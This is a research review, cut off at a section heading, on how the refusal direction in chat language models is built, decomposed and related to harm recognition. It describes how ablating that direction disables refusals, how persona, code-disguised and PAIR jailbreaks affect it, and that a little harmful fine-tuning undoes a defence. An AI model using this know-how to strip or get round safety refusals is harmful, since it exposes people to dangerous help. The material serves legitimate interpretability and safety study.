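# What the refusal direction in language models is made of, and where its parts come from

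## The refusal direction and what it means to take it apart

A chat model is a large language model that developers have trained to hold conversations, follow instructions and decline some requests. For example, it normally declines to help someone poison a neighbour. The refusal direction is a pattern in the model's internal state that accompanies such refusals. Researchers find it by comparing the model's state on harmful requests with its state on harmless ones, such as a request for a bread recipe. They can switch much of the model's refusing off or on by changing how strongly the pattern is present. The direction is useful for studying safety because it is simple but affects so much of the model's behaviour. It also raises the question of where the pattern comes from, since every chat model starts out as a model that nobody trained to refuse.

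Developers make that earlier model, the base model, by pretraining, in which a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both happen in real text. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference optimisation then shifts the model towards replies that people or other models rated higher, and reinforcement learning rewards replies that pass some check. Examples of refusal can enter at any of these stages, and the part of training that teaches refusal is called safety fine-tuning. Developers often mix it with ordinary instruction-following training, so a difference between a base model and its chat version may not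 come from safety training.

Inside either model, text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position the model holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (3,584 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google), and each layer adds something to it. The attention heads in a layer bring in information from earlier positions, and the MLP block, a small network of its own, transforms what is already there. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. Many researchers who study the insides of language models assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that one activation can lie further than another along the direction for "French" or "past tense". A good deal of evidence supports this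 assumption, but nobody has shown that it holds for every concept.

### One direction in each of thirteen models

The founding result came in 2024, from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the user's request, and subtracted one average from the other:

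*r* = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is a difference in means, and its definition is not specific to refusal. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the same quantity for any two datasets where only one exhibits a concept. *r* was interesting because of its effects in two interventions. In what follows, *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, and *x* is an activation.

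Addition: *x′* = *x* + α*r*

Ablation: *x′* = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Addition moves the activation along the direction, with α setting how far. Ablation removes the activation's component along *r̂* by subtracting (*x* · *r̂*)*r̂*, and leaves the activation unchanged at right angles to *r̂*. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer but ablated it at every layer, so that later layers could not write it back in. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce refusal, and ablation tests whether it is necessary for it. However, ablation sets the component along *r̂* to zero, which may not be its usual value on a harmless prompt.

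They had one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position, and used held-out prompts to choose the one that best controlled refusal without disturbing the model's replies to harmless requests. They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found a single direction that suppressed most refusals of harmful instructions when ablated and made the model refuse harmless ones when added.

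Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until it controlled refusal, instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of such directions, up to five dimensions wide, in which every direction they sampled was meant to control refusal and many did. The difference in means is therefore one refusal direction among many, although most studies still compute, compare and take apart that one.

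### Why a difference in means is a mixture

Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does to behaviour. They left open what it represents, and allowed that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". There is a simple reason to expect no single answer. Suppose that the activation on a prompt is a sum of contributions, one for each property of the prompt: a vector *v*₁ times the strength of the first property, plus *v*₂ times the strength of the second, and so on. Averaging over each set and subtracting then gives

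*r* = *d*₁*v*₁ + *d*₂*v*₂ + *d*₃*v*₃ + …

where each *d* is the average strength of a property in the harmful set minus its average strength in the harmless set. A property drops out only if the two sets have equal amounts of it. Anything else on which they differ goes into *r*, whether or not the experimenter had it in mind. Collecting more prompts of the same kind makes the averages less noisy and leaves the mixture exactly as it was.

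The usual prompt sets differ in several ways. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still builds the direction from 450 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 450 of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two collections differ in topic, with weapons, fraud and hacking in AdvBench and recipes, summaries and study tips in Alpaca. They also differ in wording, because a request for a bomb tends to contain the word "bomb". The model's processing adds two more differences. It may represent the AdvBench requests as harmful (harm recognition), and by the end of the prompt it may already be preparing a refusal (refusal execution). Both differ in strength between the sets, so both go into the average.

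Better-matched prompts can cancel some of this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes test prompts that use alarming words innocently: *morphine* in academic chemistry, *shoot* in competitive games, *attack* in the analysis of an election campaign. Other pairs keep the same named event or institution and change only the request, from a factual explanation to a piece of advocacy. Subtracting averages over pairs like these would remove much of the topic and vocabulary, but would do little to separate recognising harm from carrying out a refusal, because a well-trained chat model refuses nearly everything it recognises as harmful and the two vary together. Separating them requires prompts on which the model recognises harm but complies, or refuses without recognising any.

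Experiments also suggest that the direction encodes more than whether to refuse. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) added the harmful-minus-harmless direction to Gemma-2-9B-IT on requests it already declines for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a demand to see its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The model still declined in most cases, but in different language. For example, when asked for the text of its safety guidelines, it had originally introduced itself as an AI assistant, but with the direction added it refused on the ground that the information could be used to harm others. Terms from a content-safety list rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred tokens, while random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The test used only ten prompts, and the list includes the stock phrase "I cannot provide", which would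 appear in a firmer refusal of any sort. Still, the gap from the random directions is wide, and the model mostly refused with or without the added direction, so something in *r* affects how a refusal is worded.

The side effects of ablation also suggest that the difference in means contains more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating it barely changed scores on most standard tests, except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the experiments of Wollschläger and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.1 to 52.8 on that test when they ablated the difference in means, but only to 56.7 when they ablated a direction they had trained to leave harmless replies unchanged. Part of the larger drop therefore came from removing things other than refusal.

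### How large is a component's share?

Taking the direction apart means writing *r* as a sum of vectors, called its components, each with an identifiable role. If a researcher suspects that a unit vector *u*, perhaps a direction for harm recognition, is one of these components, the next question is how much of *r* it accounts for.

The geometric answer is Pythagoras's theorem. Split *r* into a part along *u* and a remainder at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of *r*, and the part along *u* takes up the fraction

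(*r* · *u*)² / |*r*|² = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between *r* and *u*. The share is the square of the cosine similarity, the number that most papers report. Take *r* = (4, 3), whose length is 5, and let *u* point along the first axis. The cosine is 4/5 = 0.8 and the share is 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for the second axis. Squaring makes middling cosines look much smaller: 0.5 becomes a quarter, and 0.3 becomes nine per cent.

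Khindkar and Povarova fitted one direction that separates harmful prompts from neutral ones, and another that separates questions about the model itself from neutral ones. The first has a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means, *r*, so 46% of *r*'s squared length lies along that direction and the other 54% lies at right angles to it. The second has a cosine of 0.24 with *r*, a share of about 6%. The plane containing both directions holds about 47% of *r*'s squared length, so the second adds barely one percentage point to the first. Simply adding the two shares would give 52%, but the directions have a cosine of 0.252 with each other, so the sum counts their overlap twice. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the difference in means as a mixture of components aligned with categories of refusal. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because there were only ten prompts per category in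 a space of 3,584 dimensions.

It helps to compare any such figure with chance and to check whether it has been squared. A random unit vector in *d* dimensions has an expected squared cosine of 1/*d* with any fixed direction. In Gemma-2-9B-IT that is about 0.03%, so even a 6% share is about two hundred times the chance level. Squaring matters for a figure in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which reports that 0.18 of one model's harm direction lies inside a subspace for moral concepts, against a chance level of about 0.04. Its formula for chance, the square root of *k*/*d* for a subspace of *k* dimensions, applies to a ratio of lengths. If 0.18 is also a ratio of lengths, it has to be squared to give the share in the sense used here, which is then only about 3%.

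A geometric share describes the arrow and leaves out what the rest of the model does with it. Let *z* be some measure of the tendency to refuse, such as the log odds that the reply opens with a refusal. For a small enough push, the change in *z* along a given axis is the size of the push times the sensitivity of *z* along that axis. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that to this first approximation the effects of components at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. A component's causal share is then its own effect divided by the total, and it need not resemble its geometric share. For *r* = (4, 3), where the geometric shares are 64% and 36%, three made-up sensitivities give three very different answers:

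| Sensitivity along the two axes | Effects of the two components | Total | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 16 and 9 | 25 | 64% and 36% |
| 1 and 4 | 4 and 12 | 16 | 25% and 75% |
| 2 and −1 | 8 and −3 | 5 | 160% and −60% |

In the first row, the two kinds of share agree because the sensitivity points the same way as *r*. In the last row, the second component works against refusal, and the first component alone has more effect than the whole direction.

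*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that swapping activations along a direction can change the output only if the prompts differ along that direction and the output depends on it. The paper names the two extreme cases in which only one condition holds. Prompts differ along a disconnected direction, but the output does not depend on it, so it could make up half of *r* and contribute nothing to refusal. Prompts do not differ along a dormant direction, but pushing on it changes the output. An equal blend of the two meets both conditions and can look exactly like where the model stores the concept, although neither half normally carries the concept through to the output.

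This is a particular danger when researchers find components by searching for a large effect. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two prompts differ by one unit along the first of two axes, and the output is equally sensitive to both axes. Copying the whole difference from one prompt to the other has an effect of 1. Copying only the part along a well-chosen direction between the two axes has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the activation along the second axis, where the prompts do not differ. Across fourteen models, on tasks such as grammatical agreement and sentiment, they found that training a direction for maximum effect regularly produces this excess, and that changing only the training objective removes most of it. They did not study refusal, but their result is a reason not to assume that a trained refusal direction is purer because its effect is stronger. The difference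 in means is less exposed to this problem because no one trains it for its effect, although Arditi and colleagues did choose its layer and position by their effect.

For refusal, too, a component's geometric share can be a poor guide to its effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, which means that two directions typically share 16% to 36% of their squared length. Yet adding any of the eleven raised refusal in nearly the same way, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. One explanation is that the output is sensitive mainly to the part they share. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction exactly at right angles to the difference in means, so its geometric share of *r* is zero, but it still controls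 refusal. Ablating it also made the activations in later layers extend less far along *r*, and ablating *r* likewise reduced how far they extended along the trained direction. Each layer computes from the output of earlier layers, so removing one component can shrink another that has no geometric overlap with it. The addition in the table holds for small changes at one place in the model, but it breaks down when a direction is ablated at every layer, which is a large change in many places. The safest way to learn what a component does is to intervene on it and measure the result, with a random direction of equal size for comparison.

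### What a component does and where it came from

Whether a component is safety-specific and whether safety fine-tuning created it are separate questions. A component is safety-specific if it acts in refusals of harmful requests and not in other refusals, such as when a user asks for tomorrow's lottery numbers or forgets to attach the document to be summarised. The two questions are easy to confuse because the phrase "safety direction" doesn't distinguish them, and because it is natural to assume that whatever serves safety came from safety training.

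Neither answer settles the other. Each cell of this table holds an imagined component that would fit it:

| | Safety fine-tuning created it | Safety fine-tuning did not create it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-specific** | A signal learned from examples of refusal, active only when the request is harmful | A representation of violent crime learned from ordinary text, which in the chat model acts only in refusals of harmful requests |
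| **Not safety-specific** | A general signal to decline, learned from the same examples but also active when the model lacks the information to answer | A pattern for apologising and saying no, learned from human dialogue and active in every kind of refusal |

The two questions also need different evidence. To learn what a component does, a researcher needs only the chat model, and can ablate the component and compare the effect on refusals of harmful requests with the effect on other refusals. To learn when the component arose, the researcher also needs at least the base model. Comparing the two models can show that a component arose during post-training, but not at which stage. Attributing it to safety fine-tuning requires either a model that had the rest of post-training without the safety part, or snapshots saved during post-training.

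The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activation spaces start with the same axes. A direction from one can therefore be tried in the other, which would make no sense for two models trained separately. Arditi and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning builds the refusal direction from scratch or repurposes something already there, and found signs of the direction in base models. Four verdicts cover the possibilities better than these two, which leave some cases out.

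A component is *inherited* if it has the same direction, is activated by the same inputs and has the same effects as in the base model. It is *repurposed* if the base model already had the feature but fine-tuning changed which inputs activate it or how strongly it responds. For example, a direction for dangerous chemistry would be repurposed if fine-tuning made it respond far more strongly when a user asks for instructions. A component is *rotated* if the base model represented the same information along a different direction, and *new* if the base model has no counterpart.

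The hardest distinction is between rotated and new components. If the base and chat models' versions of a component have a cosine of 0.7, about half the squared length of the chat model's version lies along the base model's version. The other half could be a rotation of the same representation or a separate addition that occurs alongside it. The angle alone can't distinguish these, so it is also necessary to test whether that half separates the same prompts in the base model and whether it has any effect there. Calling a component "new" also depends on the methods used to look for it, since one method may find a direction in the base model that another misses. Each verdict applies to a single component, so one refusal direction can contain components of all four kinds.

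## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse as separate components

Chat models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to look for separate components for recognising harm and for carrying out refusal. They read the model's activations at two places in the prompt instead of one.

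Software wraps each user message to a chat model in a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Arditi and colleagues had looked for the refusal direction at these tokens. Zhao and colleagues noticed that deleting these tokens makes a model refuse far fewer harmful instructions, which suggests that the refusal often forms there, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the full prompt.

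Zhao and colleagues grouped the prompts that the model handled correctly into two clusters, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and checked which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster, so the activations there group by harm. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. Among the neighbouring tokens they checked, only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

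Zhao and colleagues also raised an objection to their own reading, that the activations at the end of the prompt might still encode harm and the model might simply have misclassified the requests it handles wrongly. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to interventions. They computed a harm direction by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so only about 1% of its squared length lies along the refusal direction. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so counting refusals can't show how the two directions differ.

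### The reply-inversion task

What they needed was a task on which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. Zhao and colleagues took a request, such as making a cake, and added a question about it: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A harmful request now calls for the word that usually opens a helpful reply, and a harmless request calls for the word that sounds like a refusal. Their two worked examples come out as follows:

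| Request | Answer with no intervention | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction changes the model's answer about harm in both rows. The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and would have stayed "No" if the intervention had no effect. The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", a denial that making a bomb could cause harm. If the direction represented harm, adding it would have made "Certainly" more likely. On harmless requests in general, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction reversed the answer and the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

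The harm direction also varies more from one category of risk to another than the refusal direction does. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, the refusal signal was low overall, but for some of them the activation at the end of the instruction still grouped with those of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used this activation to build a detector. With Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text.

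A "harm" direction may also contain other things, such as how explicitly a request is worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this in Qwen3Guard, another model trained to flag unsafe requests. Adding a direction for explicit wording raised the share of harmful requests it flagged from 26% to 91%, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. A version learned entirely from harmless prompts reached 96% at a higher strength. Explicit wording is less likely to explain the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found, because the harmless requests that models refuse tend to contain alarming words, and these requests still grouped with the other harmless ones.

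### Raising recognition without raising refusal

If harm recognition is separate from refusal execution, it should be possible to strengthen recognition without changing refusal. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and on 7B models from the Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They identified the attention heads that matter most for refusal, then recorded activations with those heads working and with them disabled. Their recognition axis comes from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts while the heads are disabled. For the execution axis, they measured how much the heads change the activation on each prompt, then separated the changes on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. This should cancel any effect the heads have on all prompts alike.

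Three models were given 100 ambiguous prompts with the recognition axis added. One prompt asked for an effective way to silence someone, which is normally taken to mean asking a loud person to speak more quietly. With recognition strengthened, Llama gave a harmful reading to 42 of the prompts but refused only 4. Mistral read 74 as harmful and refused 69, and Qwen read 96 as harmful and refused 90. Strengthening recognition therefore produced harmful readings mostly without refusals in one of the three models. Even the Llama result may not show that recognition and refusal are separate, because half of the prompts ask for a piece of narrative. Llama responded to some of these with darker stories, which it would have little reason to refuse.

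In a second test, Wu and colleagues kept the refusal heads disabled and amplified recognition by up to twenty times. The replies became more toxic and the refusal rate stayed at 0%. But the researchers had chosen those heads for their role in refusal, so the result mainly shows that recognition needs them to produce a refusal. It doesn't show that a model with all its heads working can recognise harm strongly and still comply. Adding the execution axis had a more direct effect, raising refusals of everyday Alpaca instructions from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen.

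Wu and colleagues also report that the cosine between their axes starts near −0.9 in early layers and approaches chance in late ones. They interpret the early value as antagonism, but it may come from how they built the axes. *D*ₒₙ is the difference between harmful and harmless activations with the heads working, and *D*ₒff is the same difference with the heads disabled. The recognition axis follows *D*ₒff, and the execution axis follows *D*ₒₙ − *D*ₒff. If disabling the heads makes the difference longer without changing its direction, *D*ₒₙ − *D*ₒff points opposite to *D*ₒff and the cosine is −1, even without any antagonism in the model.

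### Training the two directions to move together

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler comparison, computing both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The only difference is that it reads the activations at the last token of the instruction for harm and at the template that follows for refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12, where their cosine similarity peaks, and nearly at right angles between layers 20 and 28, where it is lowest.

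They then measured activity along both directions at layer 27 during successful jailbreaks. Prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona activated the harm direction and suppressed the refusal direction. Prompts that hide the request in a programming task activated neither. But prompts from PAIR, a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it works, suppressed the harm direction and activated the refusal direction, and the model still complied. So either activity along the refusal direction at one late layer isn't enough to cause a refusal, or the direction contains something besides refusal execution.

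HARC is also the name of their training method, which is meant to close the gap that such attacks exploit. It trains a small set of added weights with a penalty that, on a harmful prompt, is

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

where *p*ₕ is the cosine between the activation and the harm direction, *p*ᵣ is the same for the refusal direction, and *m* is a target value. The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach *m*. On harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either. It applies similar penalties over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. Two further terms train the model on written refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. No term refers to the angle between the directions, but training increased their cosine in the targeted layers and in the layers after them.

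Chua and colleagues compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The attack figures below are average success rates over four kinds of jailbreak, and the last column gives refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
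| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieves most of the fall in attack success, and HARC cuts what remains by 40% to 50%. Its clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is that it refuses fewer harmless requests. Some of that may come from the term that preserves harmless behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling the directions. HARC was least effective against attacks hidden in code, where success on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Those prompts activate neither direction, which leaves little for the training to strengthen. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC.

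### Why some studies find a right angle and another finds almost one line

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports the smallest cosines. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers used 100 harmful prompts in six languages, each paired with a harmless twin. They took the harm axis from the input and the refusal direction from the output, subtracting activations on generations that complied from activations on generations that refused. The absolute cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer, so no more than 1% of either direction's squared length lay along the other. For single languages, the cosine reached 0.15.

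Despite that tiny share, the harm axis has a large effect on refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, against about 13% with a random direction of the same size. With the harm axis added in the same way, it refused only 4% of harmless requests. Adding the axis in a single pass did not work. Refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers. Adding the refusal direction produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. Harm recognition in this model acts early and over many tokens, and later computation turns it into refusal, which lies along a different direction.

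*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite geometry. The study gave eight chat models the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to send an email or query a database. The cosine between the models' harm and refusal directions was 0.76 to 0.97 of its ceiling, which is below 1 because two noisy estimates of a single direction never agree perfectly. Even 0.76, taken as a plain cosine, would be a share of 58% (0.76 squared).

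| Study | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful minus harmless, end of instruction | Refused minus accepted, end of prompt | About 0.1 in Llama 2 |
| Chua and colleagues | Harmful minus harmless, end of instruction | Same prompts, in the template after it | Highest near layer 12, low in layers 20–28 |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Harmful minus harmless twin, input | Refused minus complied, output | At most 0.10 in absolute value |
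| Rodríguez and colleagues | Harmful minus harmless, end of prompt | Refused minus complied on harmful requests, end of prompt | 0.76 to 0.97 of ceiling |

The choice of model can't explain the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues obtained 0.78 of ceiling in the same Llama model in which Chua and colleagues found the directions far apart in late layers. Rodríguez and colleagues also found at least as much alignment in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS with the harm direction taken at the instruction. Layer depth doesn't explain the gap either. Rodríguez and colleagues used the deepest layer they examined in each model, but Chua and colleagues found the widest angles in late layers, and Kompella and Mahajan found nearly a right angle at every depth.

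Token position explains much more. Rodríguez and colleagues read both directions at the last position before the reply. Subtracting harmless from harmful activations there gives almost exactly what Arditi and colleagues called the refusal direction, so the same kind of vector is called "harm" in one study and "refusal" in the other. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt group by what the model will do. If so, a harm direction computed there will consist largely of refusal.

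The choice of prompts also makes the directions more similar. Rodríguez and colleagues computed the refusal direction from harmful requests only, but this doesn't fully remove harm from the comparison, because harmful requests differ in severity. When tools were available, the models mostly refused the requests that lay furthest along the harm direction and complied with the rest, so the difference between refused and complied-with requests is still partly a difference in harm. Prompt choice can't similarly explain the low cosines that Chua and colleagues found, because they used the same prompts for both directions, and any difference in topic would affect both and make them more alike.

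The studies also define "refused" differently. Chua and colleagues computed their prompt directions without checking whether the model refused. Kompella and Mahajan sorted finished generations, so their refusal direction may include traces of the reasoning the model had already written. Rodríguez and colleagues counted the model as complying with a tool task if it called the harmful function, and had another model judge the conversations. A second judge agreed with that model on 68% to 95% of a sample, depending on the model being judged. Such errors make a refusal direction less precise, but they are unlikely to move a cosine from 0.1 to above 0.7.

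Position is only part of the explanation. The two directions that Chua and colleagues computed from replies come from the same 32 tokens, yet they are still nearly orthogonal in late layers. One direction separates harmful text from harmless text, and the other separates refusals from harmful text. These distinctions are very different once the model is writing. Most likely, recognition has its own direction while the model reads the request, becomes hard to separate from refusal just before the reply, and then becomes distinct again because of the reply's content.

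The tool study supports the view that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate components, even though their directions nearly coincide. Offering the small Llama model tools and telling it to use them cut refusals from 94% to 10%. A harm direction learned from conversation still ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one about 81% of the time. At similar positions along the harm direction, the models were much more likely to refuse in conversation than with tools, so the same degree of recognition can lead to different actions. In another model, OLMo-3, refusal depends on only the part of the harm direction that overlaps with moral concepts.

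### Refusal words or a decision to decline

Calling the other component "refusal execution" assumes that it makes the model decline, but it might only make words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely. Reply inversion supports this objection. With the refusal direction added, the model answered the bomb question wrongly, using a word that often appears in refusals, instead of saying that it couldn't discuss the matter. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the signal as shallow.

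Ordinary refusals don't show whether the refusal direction carries a decision to refuse or only a signal for the opening word. When the direction is added to a request for a cake recipe, the model apologises and says that it cannot provide the information. Either signal would produce this reply, because a model that has been pushed into writing "Sorry" will usually continue with the refusal that normally follows.

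Tool tasks offer a better test because complying means calling a function, and researchers can check whether the call happened. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from conversations and tool tasks together, after removing the average difference between the two settings. When they ablated this direction, models carried out harmful tool tasks they had previously refused. This is hard to explain if the direction affects only the choice between apologetic and helpful phrases. However, refusals in tool tasks begin with prose rather than a function call, so the direction could still encode how the reply starts.

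The form of the reply seems to matter, especially in late layers. Rodríguez and colleagues could compare a refusal direction from conversation with one from tool tasks in only two of the eight models, because the others complied too rarely in conversation. Relative to its ceiling, the cosine between the two directions fell with depth in both models. In Ministral-3-8B it started at 0.66 and ended at 0.40, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it started at 0.54 and ended at 0.25. If a single decision signal served both settings, the cosine would have stayed close to its ceiling. These figures are consistent with a component that is partly a shared tendency to decline and partly a plan for the particular words or format, with the plan making up more of it towards the output.

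### What the split implies about origin

All of these experiments on recognition and execution used models that had already been post-trained, so they give evidence about how the components function but not about where they come from. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the behaviour they found comes from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training or training with tools.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal signals of harm and refusal both hardly changed, although the models' behaviour had reversed. Because both signals persisted, the result doesn't show that harm recognition lies deeper than refusal or came first. The harm signal's persistence also doesn't show when it was learned, since learning to comply gives a model no particular reason to stop recognising harm.

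Snapshots from training are better evidence. An exploratory study, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, took harm directions from different stages of training and added them to the finished chat model. Those from late in pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, and those from any stage of post-training worked much better. Some of what the chat model uses to recognise harm was therefore present before post-training. The weaker effect of the pretraining directions could mean that post-training rotated this representation or added something new alongside it.

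## What safety refusals share with other refusals

Chat models also decline requests that would harm nobody. A model may say that it doesn't know who painted an obscure portrait, that a question is missing necessary information, or that it has no childhood to describe. Comparing these refusals with refusals of harmful requests helps isolate the safety-specific part of the refusal direction. The parts that both kinds of refusal share belong to declining in general. Whatever remains could be specific to safety, including harm recognition, although some of it may reflect differences in topic and wording that don't affect refusal.

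### Taking out the common part

Let *r̂* again be the refusal direction scaled to length one. Let *ĉ* be a unit vector for refusal in general. Projecting *r̂* onto *ĉ* splits it into two parts at right angles:

*r̂* = (*r̂* · *ĉ*) *ĉ* + *m*

The common part, along *ĉ*, accounts for a share of the direction's squared length equal to the squared cosine, and the remainder *m* accounts for the rest. If the cosine were 0.9, for example, the common part would account for 81% of the squared length and the remainder for 19%. The remainder would then be √0.19, or about 0.44, times as long as the whole direction.

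The answer depends heavily on how researchers estimate *ĉ*. Averaging the safety direction *r̂* with the direction for another kind of refusal guarantees some overlap between *r̂* and *ĉ*, because *ĉ* then contains part of *r̂*. If two unit vectors have cosine *k*, each has a share of (1 + *k*)/2 of its squared length along their average, so even two directions at right angles would each have a share of one half. Estimating *ĉ* from non-safety refusals alone is safer, because an unrelated safety direction will then have a share near zero.

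### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took their eleven kinds of refusal from four collections of prompts. Seven kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four come from a collection called CoCoNot:

- humanizing requests, which presume that the model has a body or a personal history
- incomplete requests, which leave out necessary information
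- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer
- unsupported requests, such as transcribing a recording for a model that handles only text

Joad and colleagues grouped the eleven directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT by cosine similarity and found two blocks, one for safety and content policy and one for these four kinds. Cosines range from 0.39 to 0.92 within the safety block and from 0.46 to 0.80 within the other. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

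The published cosines are enough to carry out the split described above. Let *ĉ* be the average of the four non-safety directions, rescaled to length one. The cosine of a safety direction with *ĉ* is then the sum of its cosines with the four, divided by the length of their sum, which is 3.43. For harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a general safety collection, this gives (0.234 + 0.127 + 0.310 + 0.297)/3.43 = 0.28, a share of 8%. The same calculation for all seven gives:

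| Safety direction | Source of refused prompts | Source of harmless prompts | Cosine with *ĉ* | Common share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | XSTest | XSTest | 0.14 | 2% | 98% |
| General harmful requests | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.28 | 8% | 92% |
| Inappropriate topics | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| Help with crimes | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.54 | 30% | 70% |
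| Hate speech | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.55 | 30% | 70% |
| Unqualified advice | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.65 | 42% | 58% |
| Harmful requests | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.74 | 55% | 45% |

The size of the common share closely tracks where the prompts came from. All four non-safety directions are computed by subtracting WildGuardMix prompts from CoCoNot prompts, and the safety direction computed the same way has the largest common share. The two directions that draw both sets of prompts from one collection have the smallest. So some of the apparent overlap probably comes from a difference in style between collections. Joad and colleagues found that every kind of refusal covers many subjects, but prompts on the same subject can still differ in style.

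The WildGuardMix direction is the closest of the eleven to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, so 8% is the most relevant figure in the table. But ablating that direction changed fewer than 2% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed set of prompts, so it may contain little of what makes the model refuse.

### Ablating a safety direction and testing other refusals

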